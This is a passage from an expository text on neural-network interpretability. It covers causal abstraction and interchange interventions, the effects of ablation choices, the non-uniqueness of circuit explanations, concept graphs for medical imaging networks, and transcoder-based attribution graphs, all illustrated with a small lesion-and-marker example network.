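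Their 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one group of units holds the sum of the first two. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), copying this group's values from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the group held only the first number, and the network added the second later, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

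For the example network, the hypothesis is that "y is L or M". The middle variable, D, is 1 if there is a lesion or a marker, and the output equals D. In the base input, L = M = 0, so h1 and h2 are both 0. In the source input, L = M = 1, so h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Copying D from the source makes the simple model's output 1, so the network should also give 1.

If D corresponds to h1 alone, copying h1 gives y = 2 − 0 = 2, which contradicts the hypothesis. If D corresponds to h1 and h2 together, copying both gives y = 2 − 1 = 1, which agrees with it.

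The four possible patients form 16 pairs of base and source. The alignment with h1 alone gives the right output for 10 of these pairs, and the alignment with both units gives it for all 16. The share of right outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy, which is 0.625 for h1 alone and 1 for both units. It depends on how strictly the program compares the outputs. If any output above 0.5 counted as "disease", an output of 2 would no longer contradict the hypothesis, and h1 alone would be right for 14 of the 16 pairs.

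The perfect score is also weaker evidence for the diagram than it seems. The output depends only on h1 and h2, so copying both always reproduces the source's output, and any hypothesis with the right table of inputs and outputs would pass. A more detailed diagram can be tested more strictly. In it, h1 stands for the number of findings (lesion and marker), h2 stands for "both are present", and the output is h1 minus h2. This diagram passes even when the program copies h1 and h2 separately, and it correctly implies that copying h1 alone gives 2. The two diagrams do not conflict. A doctor may need only "lesion or marker", but an engineer who plans to edit h2 needs the detailed version.

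Trained networks can fail these tests. Geiger and colleagues applied them to two language models that judged the logical relation between two sentences. A model based on BERT, a transformer, was 88% accurate and partly matched a tree-shaped diagram of the logic. An older kind of network was 46% accurate and did not match the diagram.

Since a match is usually partial, the 2023 paper also defines approximate abstraction. Researchers choose how often to test each intervention, how to measure a mismatch, and which summary to report, such as the average mismatch or the worst one. A diagram could therefore have a low average mismatch and still be wrong about a rare combination of findings.

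### Replacing a unit with zero, an average or another patient's value

Ablation is a cruder intervention that removes a unit's contribution. In the earlier example, setting h2 to zero for a patient with a lesion and a marker raises the output to 2. The intact network never outputs 2, because h1 is 2 only when both findings are present, and h2 is then always 1. In a larger network, ablation would give later layers activations unlike any in training, which is the same problem that the impossible black caused in the breast MRI study.

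Researchers can also replace a unit's activation with its average over many patients, or with its activation for another patient, which is called resampling. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average of h2 is 0.25, and a resampled h2 is 0 three times out of four and 1 otherwise. The normal output for both patients in this table is 1.

| Replacement for h2 | Output with a lesion only | Output with a lesion and a marker |
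|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Resampled | 1 or 0 (0.75 on average) | 2 or 1 (1.75 on average) |

For the patient with only a lesion, h2 is already 0, so zeroing it changes nothing and suggests that the unit plays no part in the diagnosis. Replacing h2 with its average does change it, and suggests that the unit supports the diagnosis. Both results are correct for the change that was made.

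In the example, the average is also a value that h2 never takes, and it depends on which patients are chosen. At a hospital where half the patients have both findings and the rest have neither, the average would be 0.5. Resampling uses only real activations, but it can still combine values that never occur together, such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.

Copying h1 alone in the interchange test produced this same combination. That test was fair because the alignment left h2 out, which implies that h2 can keep its old activation without affecting the answer. An ablation done without a hypothesis has no expected result to compare with.

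These choices also matter in large models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that switching between zero, average and resampled replacement can change which part of a network appears to perform a task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found that faithfulness scores for such parts are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. It is therefore hard to evaluate a diagram based on ablation without knowing which replacement was used.

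### Several diagrams can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether only one diagram can pass such tests. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively for parts that could do the task.

In one search, they looked for parts of the network that gave the right outputs with everything else removed, and then for ways to interpret each unit in those parts as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They found 85 parts with an average of about 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that passed every interchange test. They found 159 alignments, including some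 for each algorithm.

One reason for the large numbers is that a unit's activations can be divided into "on" and "off" at different points. In the example network, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as on, h1 means "lesion or marker", and if only 2 counts, it means "lesion and marker". Méloux and colleagues required each step of a diagram to follow from the step before. This rules out the second interpretation, because h1 and h2 would both be off for a healthy patient and for a patient with only a lesion, but the network gives them different outputs. In the researchers' own networks, hundreds of interpretations usually remained.

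The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. Networks that have to use their units efficiently may therefore allow fewer explanations.

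These networks are small, so the problem may not carry over to larger ones. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, only four basic cases can tell the diagrams apart. A medical network would provide many more cases, but it would also have many more units from which to build rival diagrams. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does.

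Another reply is that a diagram only needs to be useful. If two diagrams predict the same result for every change anyone might make, it hardly matters which one a hospital uses. But if they show the marker's influence in different units, an engineer who wants to remove that influence needs to know which is right. Choosing the simplest diagram does not always settle the question, because several can be equally simple.

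More demanding experiments are a better answer. Suppose a developer adds copies of h1 and h2 to the example network, called h3 and h4, and makes the output the larger of h1 − h2 and h3 − h4. Either pair alone reproduces the table, so there are two equally simple diagrams, and removing one pair changes nothing. An interchange test rules out both diagrams. It runs the network on a patient with a lesion but replaces the values of h1 and h2 with those from a healthy patient. If that pair alone determined the output, the output would fall to 0, but it stays at 1 because of the other pair. The same happens when only h3 and h4 are replaced, so a correct diagram has to include both pairs.

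*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination and recommends richer interventions as the main remedy. If several diagrams still fit equally well, it advises researchers to report all of them. It also points out that dropping tests can never make a perfect explanation unique, since any diagram that passed all the tests will still pass the remaining ones.

Diagrams that look different may also describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a text, varying how common the words were. The circuits contained different connections, but in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* instead varied reasonable choices in the analysis and found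 that the resulting circuits could not replace one another. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two diagrams are interchangeable.

Unstable results do not prove that several diagrams are equally correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits changed substantially with the data sample and the analysis, but notes that some of this variation could be noise that more data would reduce. If two diagrams really fit equally well, more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

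### Maps that can fit any diagram

So far, each variable has corresponded to whole units, but a network can spread a concept over several. Suppose two units hold a = L + M and b = L − M, where L stands for the lesion and M for the marker. Then L is (a + b)/2, so computing it requires both units. To add a lesion to the network's representation of a patient who has only a marker, a program converts a = 1 and b = −1 into L = 0 and M = 1, changes L to 1, and converts back to a = 2 and b = 0. The conversion is linear because it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results.

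Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. Researchers could not match groups of whole units to the expected algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activations of a layer, which is a linear transformation.

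The definition of abstraction does not require the conversion to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible conversion is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
2. Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
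3. Each layer has activations that would lead to any given output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to fit the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition explains much of the result. If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough conversion can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and adjust the activations to produce the right output. The conversion then implements the algorithm, even if the network does not.

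The example network does not meet this condition. A patient with only a lesion and a patient with only a marker both have h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no conversion can recover which finding was present. A diagram with a separate "lesion" variable in this layer would fail no matter how flexible the conversion is. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks come close to meeting the condition in practice.

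They also showed the problem in experiments. They tested language models with random weights on a task that involved working out who receives an object, as in a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The random models could not do the task, yet non-linear conversions reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear conversions came close to this only after the model was fully trained.

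Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining the network well. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child can tell whether pairs of shapes and pairs of faces match because she compares the relations between them, she should also be able to do so for pairs of arrows.

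Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. Their conversions worked on test sentences they had not been fitted to, but failed when all the names were also new. An ordinary test on held-out data was therefore too easy. A comparable test for a medical network would fit the conversion on scans from one hospital and check the diagram on scans from another.

Allowing only linear conversions is a simpler safeguard, but it could miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the restriction, although their results make it look attractive.

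Researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control, and takes its name from a 2009 study in which standard methods appeared to detect a dead salmon's responses to photographs of people. Twenty copies can be enough, because the probability that the diagram would fit the trained network better than all twenty by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Such a result would be evidence that the fit depends on something the network learned, although a rival diagram might pass the same control.

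## Concept graphs drawn from trained medical networks

A concept graph is a decision diagram whose boxes stand for concepts a doctor could recognise, such as "tumour boundary" or "haemorrhage". Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs*, proposed a way to draw one from a trained network without anyone labelling the concepts in advance. They wanted to combine the readability of a small hand-built disease model, in which every box stands for a known sign, with the accuracy of a deep network.

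### Grouping filters by their weights

The user first picks some layers to study. Kori and colleagues average the grids of weights in a deeper filter into a single grid and add information about each weight's position, which makes mirror-image filters easier to tell apart. A clustering program then groups filters whose grids are close together, using a chosen distance as the cutoff. In BioExp, the paper's software, the function that builds the graph sets this cutoff at 0.5.

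Each cluster becomes a box in the graph, on the assumption that filters with similar weights detect the same thing. To support this assumption, Kori and colleagues cite earlier work on photographs, which found that the distance between two images' activations in a network's final layers is a good measure of how similar the images look to people. But the clustering uses distances between weights, not activations.

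Averaging can also hide differences between filters. If one filter applies a grid of weights only to a feature map of tumour edges, and another applies the same grid only to a map of blood vessels, their averages are identical and they would join the same cluster. In the example network, h1 and h2 both have weights of 1 and 1 and differ only in their bias, which the clustering ignores. They would share a box even though h1 counts the findings and h2 detects when both are present. The rescaled version of h2 described earlier, with weights of 100, would probably go in a different box.

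### Locating and naming a cluster

To find out what a cluster responds to, the program cuts the network off after the cluster's layer, sets the weights of every other filter in that layer to zero, and averages the remaining feature maps into one number. It then runs Grad-CAM as if this number were the score for a diagnosis, using the feature maps of the layer before. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the scan activate the cluster. It cannot show whether the diagnosis depends on the cluster, because the program has removed the later layers that lead to the diagnosis.

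A person then names the cluster by looking at the maps. Kori and colleagues used a brain atlas to describe the MRI scans. In a network for retinal photographs, they describe three clusters as yellow or pale yellow spots that "may be" hard exudates, the fatty deposits that leak from damaged blood vessels. One cluster in the MRI network covers both the side of the brain and the boundary of the tumour core, and each network has a cluster that matches no part of the image.

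The name given to a cluster may be wrong even when its map is clear. A cluster whose map follows the edge of a tumour might respond to any sharp change in brightness, rather than to tumour edges specifically. Finding out which would require testing it on scans with similar edges but no tumour.

Kori and colleagues checked the clusters by eye in two ways. To test consistency, they compared each cluster's maps across patients and found that the maps highlighted similar structures wherever the tumour or optic disc was. To test robustness, they replaced a cluster's weights with random ones drawn from a bell curve fitted to that cluster. The new maps looked like the originals, whereas weights drawn from the whole layer's distribution gave maps that varied between draws.

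The robustness check is weaker than it seems, because weights drawn from a cluster's own distribution tend to be closer to the originals than weights drawn from the whole layer. The maps they produce should therefore change less, even if the cluster does not detect a single concept. The paper does not report a control using clusters from a copy of the network with random weights, which would have been useful.

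### Drawing arrows and reading paths

The arrows depend on normalised mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). To test for an arrow from cluster i in one layer to cluster j in a later one, the program takes these steps:

1. Set every cluster except i to zero in the earlier layer, and record the later layer's feature maps.
2. Also set every cluster except j to zero in the later layer, and record the maps again.
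3. Draw the arrow if the normalised mutual information between the two recordings is above a threshold T.

Kori and colleagues reason that a high value means much of the information from cluster i reaches the later layer through cluster j. They give no value for T, although the number of arrows in the graph depends on it.

Setting clusters to zero is an intervention, so the arrows reflect something about how the network behaves. But the second step changes less than it appears to, because filters in the same layer normally don't affect each other, and zeroing the others leaves cluster j's feature maps unchanged. The comparison therefore measures how much cluster j's maps reveal about the whole layer when only cluster i feeds it, not how much cluster j would change if cluster i changed in an otherwise normal network.

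The difference can make real arrows disappear. Treat L and M in the example network as two clusters that feed h2 = ReLU(L + M − 1). With M set to zero, h2 is 0 for every patient, with or without a lesion. A constant carries no information, so the graph has no arrow from L to h2, and for the same reason it has none from M. Yet adding a lesion to a patient with a marker changes h2 from 0 to 1. A cluster that responds only to a combination of signs could end up with no arrows pointing to it. (The documentation for BioExp describes hiding the first cluster and watching for changes in the second, which is closer to an ordinary ablation and could find these arrows.)

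A layer with only one active cluster is also unlike anything that occurred in training, so the test has the same weakness as other zero ablations.

Finally, the program lists every path of arrows from the input to a chosen output. Kori and colleagues call these paths inference trails and present them as the steps the network takes to reach its answer. But even if every arrow in a trail is correct, information may not pass along the whole trail. For example, a cluster for the tumour's boundary might get information about the left edge from one cluster and pass on information only about the right edge. The graph also omits the layers the user did not select, and Kori and colleagues describe it as representative, not complete. They do not report how much removing a trail changes the diagnosis, and in slides about the method they list estimating the importance of trails as future work.

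### The brain tumour and retinopathy networks

Kori and colleagues tried the method on two networks. The first, a common design called a U-Net, outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They used data from the BraTS challenge, which contains nearly 300 scans with tumours marked by experts. On 48 validation scans, the network's Dice scores were 0.788 for the whole tumour, 0.743 for the tumour core and 0.649 for the enhancing tumour, the part that appears bright after an injection of contrast dye. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match. Kori and colleagues were not aiming for the best accuracy.

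The other network grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). Its data came from the APTOS collection of around 5,500 retinal photographs. On the validation images, its grades and the labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The clusters in both networks were poorly separated. Kori and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares a filter's average distance from the other filters in its cluster with its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. For distances of 4 and 5, the score is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and a score near 0 means the filter lies on the border between two clusters. The average score was 0.241 for the tumour network and 0.20 for the retinopathy network.

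Kori and colleagues call these clusters "weak but significant", but a silhouette score does not test statistical significance. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) grouped features from tissue images and described a fall in silhouette score from 0.355 to 0.191 as declining quality. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but it places both of Kori and colleagues' networks towards the poor end.

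In the tumour network, the early clusters matched edges and the later ones matched parts of the tumour. One path to the enhancing tumour ran through concave edges, white matter, the tumour's boundary, the side of the brain and the tumour's lower boundary. Kori and colleagues describe the network's attention as moving from the outside of the brain to the inside of the tumour. The path they print fits that description only loosely, because it returns to the side of the brain after reaching the tumour. Some progress towards the tumour is expected anyway, because a network trained to outline tumours has to produce those outlines in its last layers.

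The path to "severe" retinopathy began with the optic cup and hard exudates, continued through blood vessels and soft exudates, and ended with a cluster named "dot-blot hemorrhages/laser scar marks". Haemorrhages are a sign of the disease, while laser scars are left by its treatment. A network that relied on the scars would be recognising patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed, much like the chest X-ray network that did better on patients with drains. The graph can't show which of the two the network used, because both are in the same cluster.

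### Comments from two clinicians

One radiologist, commenting on the tumour paths, noted that the network's attention moved from the sides of the brain towards the middle, and thought its step-by-step approach resembled a radiologist's thinking. Maps of the tumour's boundary could also help neurosurgeons avoid healthy tissue. One ophthalmologist identified exudates, haemorrhages, the optic cup and laser scars along a retinopathy path. Kori and colleagues found it interesting that these features had emerged without labels.

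The radiologist also said that neuroradiologists recognise a glioma, a common type of brain tumour, at once on this kind of MRI scan, and that this perception generally cannot be broken down into steps like those in the graph. If so, there is no expert sequence of steps to compare with the network's path, which is a reason not to judge the paths by their resemblance to expert reasoning. The path could still describe the network correctly, since the network need not work as a radiologist does.

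These comments from two people, who knew what they were looking at, suggest that the paths are plausible, but Kori and colleagues did not ask them to tell real paths from scrambled ones or to predict the network's mistakes from its graph. The radiologist expected maps of the tumour's boundary and core to increase confidence in the network, which would be a drawback if the paths were wrong.

### Autoencoded activations in a Bayesian network

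In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) had already tried to avoid unrealistic ablations, which they attributed to the complicated correlations between units in a layer.

Harradon and colleagues intervene on a compressed version of the activations. They insert three or four autoencoders at intervals in the network. These are small networks that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. Here the code is a set of small images, each of which serves as a concept. Training mainly penalises changes to the original network's final output, but also favours codes that are smooth and mostly zero. The researchers balanced these goals by adjusting the settings until the output "seemed reasonable", so the method depended on their judgement of plausibility before they drew any graph.

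The researchers then ran the network on many pictures, setting each coded image to zero with a probability of 0.1, and recorded the results. They reduced each coded image to its average and classed the average as low or high. They fitted a causal Bayesian network to these data, which is a causal diagram that gives the probability of each node's values given the values of the nodes that point to it.

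Harradon and colleagues chose the arrows in this diagram themselves, and the data determined only the probabilities. They drew an arrow from every node in a layer to every node in the next, and from the picture's true label to the first layer of concepts. The arrows from the label describe how a scene produces a picture, as a disease diagram describes how a disease produces a scan, while the other arrows describe the network.

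A concept's effect is the change in an output's probability when the concept is set to a value, averaged over the concept's values. In a network that detects pedestrians, a concept that seemed to match a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to match feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues named these concepts by looking at pictures with similar codes. They do not show what the concept with the largest effect, 0.175, responds to.

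The interventions are causal, and probably more realistic than setting raw activations to zero. But the effects are calculated from the fitted diagram, and Harradon and colleagues do not report whether it correctly predicts new interventions on the original network. The diagram could easily get these wrong, because averaging discards position. A head above a body and a head beside a body could give the same "high" values but have different effects on the next layer. The tests used only photographs of birds and pedestrians.

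### Concepts from radiology reports

Naming is less of a problem if the names come from doctors. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, took their concepts from the reports that accompany chest X-rays. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 473,000 images and 206,000 reports, and a program that detects whether a report describes a finding as present or absent.

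For each concept, such as an abnormal heart outline, Singla and colleagues used the lasso to fit a model that predicts the concept from the activations of one layer. The lasso sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the units with nonzero coefficients become the concept's node. These units are correlated with the concept, but Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not use them for its diagnosis.

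They therefore added mediation analysis, with the concept's units as the mediator. A generative network supplies the second input by altering each X-ray until the classifier's decision flips. The indirect effect is the new score divided by the old score, minus 1, averaged over images. For example, if copying in the units for the heart's outline raises the score for an enlarged heart from 0.4 to 0.6, the effect is 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5.

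The same calculation for the whole altered image gave 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.96 for oedema and 0.89 for fluid around the lungs. Singla and colleagues take these values to confirm that the altered images flip the decision. By their formula, though, 0.97 means the score nearly doubles on average. Doubling would take a score of 0.3 past a cut-off of 0.5, but not a score of 0.1.

The concepts with the largest indirect effects matched the signs that the medical literature associates with each diagnosis. Units chosen at random, a control missing from Kori and colleagues' graph, had little effect. TCAV, an earlier method that measures how the score responds to a small step in a concept's direction, chose the same ten concepts for each diagnosis in a slightly different order. The intervention gives better grounds than TCAV for believing that the units matter.

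It gives weaker evidence that the names are accurate. Singla and colleagues found that one unit could belong to several concepts, so copying the units for the heart's outline may also copy information about something else. The lasso model can also select a unit because that unit cancels noise in another, as the suppressors described earlier do.

Singla and colleagues also fitted a small decision tree that predicts the classifier's diagnosis from the concept scores. As they added concepts in order of rank, the tree's recall (the share of positive cases it identified) rose at first and then fell. The tree may be a useful summary, but its branches come from correlations, so a path down the tree does not show the order in which the network computes anything. The mediation analysis does not test for arrows between concepts.

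### Interaction graphs

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, drew a graph that leaves out the inside of the network. The bottom row has one node for each part of the input, which is either present or masked. Each node in the middle row stands for a combination of parts and switches on only if all of them are present. Arrows lead from the parts to their combination and from each combination to the output, which is the sum of the effects of all the combinations that are on.

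The effect of a combination S, known in game theory as its Harsanyi dividend, is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′)

where the sum runs over every set S′ of parts within S, including the empty set and S itself, and v(S′) is the network's output when only the parts in S′ are present. For a patient with a lesion and a marker, the example network gives w(L) = 1, w(M) = 1 and w(L and M) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The three effects add up to the correct output of 1. Splitting each effect equally among the parts involved gives the Shapley values, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each finding.

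Ren and colleagues proved that the complete graph reproduces the network's output for all 2ⁿ ways of masking an input with n parts. They call this faithfulness, but it applies only to the outputs. The graph has 2ⁿ effects to match 2ⁿ outputs, so it would fit any function, including a network with random weights. It also gives the same effects for the network y = L + ReLU(M − 2L), which has no unit that detects the combination of lesion and marker.

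For the same reason, some of their test results give little evidence about whether the graph describes the network's workings. For one network trained to recognise commercials in television news, the graph's average squared error on masked inputs was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 131 for Shapley values, but the theorem guarantees that the graph's error is zero, apart from rounding.

Most of the effects were close to zero, and 10 to 100 combinations were usually enough to approximate the output, which was not guaranteed. Ren and colleagues also tested the method on formulas whose combinations they knew in advance. On one set, the combinations it found matched the known ones perfectly, with an overlap of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for an older measure, the Shapley interaction index. On two networks trained to reproduce formulas made of "and" and "or", the overlap was 0.97 and 0.98.

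The graph also depends on the baseline values that replace masked parts. Ren and colleagues adjusted these values within narrow limits to make the graph simpler. In the example network, a baseline with a marker reduces all three effects and the Shapley values to 0.

Two networks trained on the same task may also have different graphs. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and scored the overlap between their effects from 0 to 1. For one design, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.40 on three datasets. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to fool it, raised this to between 0.45 and 0.57.

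Ren and colleagues tested the method on text, tables and simple images, but not on medical scans, which have too many combinations of patches to evaluate. They acknowledge that the method is not computationally efficient.

| Graph | Node | Arrow | Intervention | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kori and colleagues | Cluster of filters with similar weights, named by eye | Mutual information above a threshold | Set the other clusters to zero | Maps judged by eye, comments from two clinicians |
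| Harradon and colleagues | Part of a compressed code, named by eye | Assumed from the order of the layers, with fitted probabilities | Set parts of the code to zero | Inspection of similar pictures |
| Singla and colleagues | Units that predict a finding in radiology reports | Effect on the diagnosis through those units | Copy activations from an altered scan | Medical literature, randomly chosen units |
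| Ren and colleagues | Combination of input parts | Contribution to the output when all the parts are present | Mask parts of the input | Formulas with known combinations |

All four methods include real interventions, but these show only that certain filters, codes, units or pixels affect something else. None of the studies tested the further prediction that follows from a name such as "tumour boundary". If the name is right, copying the cluster's activations from another patient's scan should move the boundary that the network draws and leave the rest of its output mostly unchanged. A hospital could run this test, called an interchange intervention, on the tumour network without relying on anyone's judgement of whether the graph looks sensible.

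### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of Kori and colleagues' method on another medical network. Two reviews, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) and *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), describe it alongside other techniques. The method's code was last updated in March 2023, according to the Ecosyste.ms entry *Explainability of Deep Learning Models*.

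Kori soon moved away from clustering weights. *GLANCE* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) trains a second network to generate images from the classifier's internal features. The program changes one feature, generates the corresponding image, passes it back through the classifier and records which other features have changed. It draws an arrow if the change is above a threshold, then intervenes further to remove arrows that reflect only an indirect effect. The images were of faces and of handwritten digits, and for the digits the true relations between some features were known.

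This is a better test of arrows, because they can be compared with a right answer. But an arrow in GLANCE from the thickness of a pen stroke to its brightness describes how the classifier represents the making of digits. It is similar to an arrow in a disease diagram, and does not show how the classifier decides that a digit is a 6. GLANCE also scored 0.97 for faithfulness, against 0.22 for Grad-CAM, on a measure that the paper introduced. This measure favours GLANCE because it is the information that an explanation shares with the features from which GLANCE computes its explanations.

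The closest successor to the original graph is the *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024), which clusters the activations of image segments in each layer instead of the weights. An arrow's strength is the share of the later concept's segments whose activations would move closer to that concept after a small push towards the earlier one. This share is computed from a gradient, so it can miss effects that only a large change would reveal.

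Kowal and colleagues also checked their graph more thoroughly. For 50 kinds of everyday object, they suppressed a randomly chosen concept in each layer, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to produce higher scores for it. When a network mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, they used the graph to trace the error partly to the tricycle's folding hood. A similar analysis of a missed tumour would be useful, but the paper does not include medical images.

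Other graphs do not show causes inside a network. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes BAGEL, which trains a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a concept is present. The result shows where information about a concept is available, but the network might not use it. In the lung study *CT-integrated pathophysiology-guided, clinically causal cognition-led interpretable lesion context characterization and risk reasoning*, the nodes are tumours, vessels and parts of the lung's lining, and distances and points of contact on the scan replace the arrows. This graph maps the patient's anatomy rather than the network, and may help a doctor assess the risk of a procedure.

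Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used concepts without a graph to explain pathology-slide classifiers in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. Their method, SCOPE, explains a trained classifier with terms from a fixed list of tissue features, which a model trained on pathology images and text matches to the slide. When the method spread the credit over the whole list, the explanations were no better than a random baseline. When it could use only a few terms, it recovered a substantial part of what pathologists already knew about the tissue. Both versions produce lists of real medical terms, so a reader could easily have found the useless explanations plausible. Lazard and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for experts to check.

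Some recent work builds the concepts or their effects into the network during training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses mediation analysis as a training goal. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) classify skin lesions with a network that contains its own concept graph, although the concepts are still named afterwards, for display only.

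## Circuits and attribution graphs

Kori and colleagues switched off most of a layer at a time to find out which clusters were connected. Researchers who study language models can calculate connections directly. They split a network's activations into simpler parts, called features, and compute how much each active feature added to each later one for a single input. They show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph. Others have since applied the method, or parts of it, to photographs, image generators and medical models.

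### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to describe the activations of one layer as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 2, and the available patterns are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Twice the first pattern plus the second gives (3, 2), so the three features, one for each pattern, have activations of 2, 1 and 0. Real sparse autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, and almost all are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single thing, even if the layer's units each stand for several.

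For a layer with activations x, the feature activations are z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and the reconstruction is W₂z + b₂, where the columns of W₂ are the patterns. Training brings the reconstruction close to x while holding most entries of z at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest few.

A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer contains but not how the network computed it, a gap that transcoders address. After each attention step, a transformer passes every position separately through a small neural network called the MLP. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a sparse set of features, so it can replace the MLP.

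*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent a pattern that the network builds up over several layers, which makes the attribution graph much simpler.

### From single interventions to whole graphs

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces the study of circuits to work on vision models in 2020. Researchers then looked for circuits in language models by intervening on one component at a time. Each intervention requires a new run of the network, so testing every connection takes a lot of compute. More recent methods use gradients to approximate many interventions at once, often with features from sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

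Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, build a graph for one input in these steps:

1. Replace every MLP with transcoder features. This gives the replacement model.
2. Add to each reconstruction whatever it lacks compared with the real MLP's output. Each correction becomes an error node.
3. Fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at the values they had for this input.
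4. Compute an arrow from every active feature, input and error node to every later feature and to the output.

Steps 1 to 3 produce the local replacement model. For the chosen input its output is exactly the original's, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of the arrow from source s to target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the change in the target's sum, before its ReLU, for each unit of change in the source. Apart from constants, the arrows entering a feature add up to this sum.

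Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the network attended there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the method cannot show.

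### A small graph with an error node

In the example network, the output is 1 for a patient with both a lesion and a marker. Suppose a transcoder replaces h1 and h2 with two features, one equal to L and one equal to M, and each adds 2/3 of its activation to the output. (Without a constant term, 2/3 is the best fit if the four kinds of patient are equally common.) For this patient, the two contributions add up to 4/3, so the error node has to add −1/3.

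| Source | Activation | Linear effect on output | Weight of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion feature | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Marker feature | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Error node | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | | | 1 |

Two more arrows, each with a weight of 1, run from L to the lesion feature and from M to the marker feature. No arrow points to the error node, because the method cannot trace what produced it.

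The total is correct, but the graph implies that the output would fall to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 without the marker, whereas the real network would still output 1. h2 detects the combination of lesion and marker, but the transcoder has no feature for it, so the error node includes its effect. A better transcoder would have a third feature, active only when both findings are present, that subtracts 1 while the other two add 1 each. It would leave no error and correctly predict what happens without the marker.

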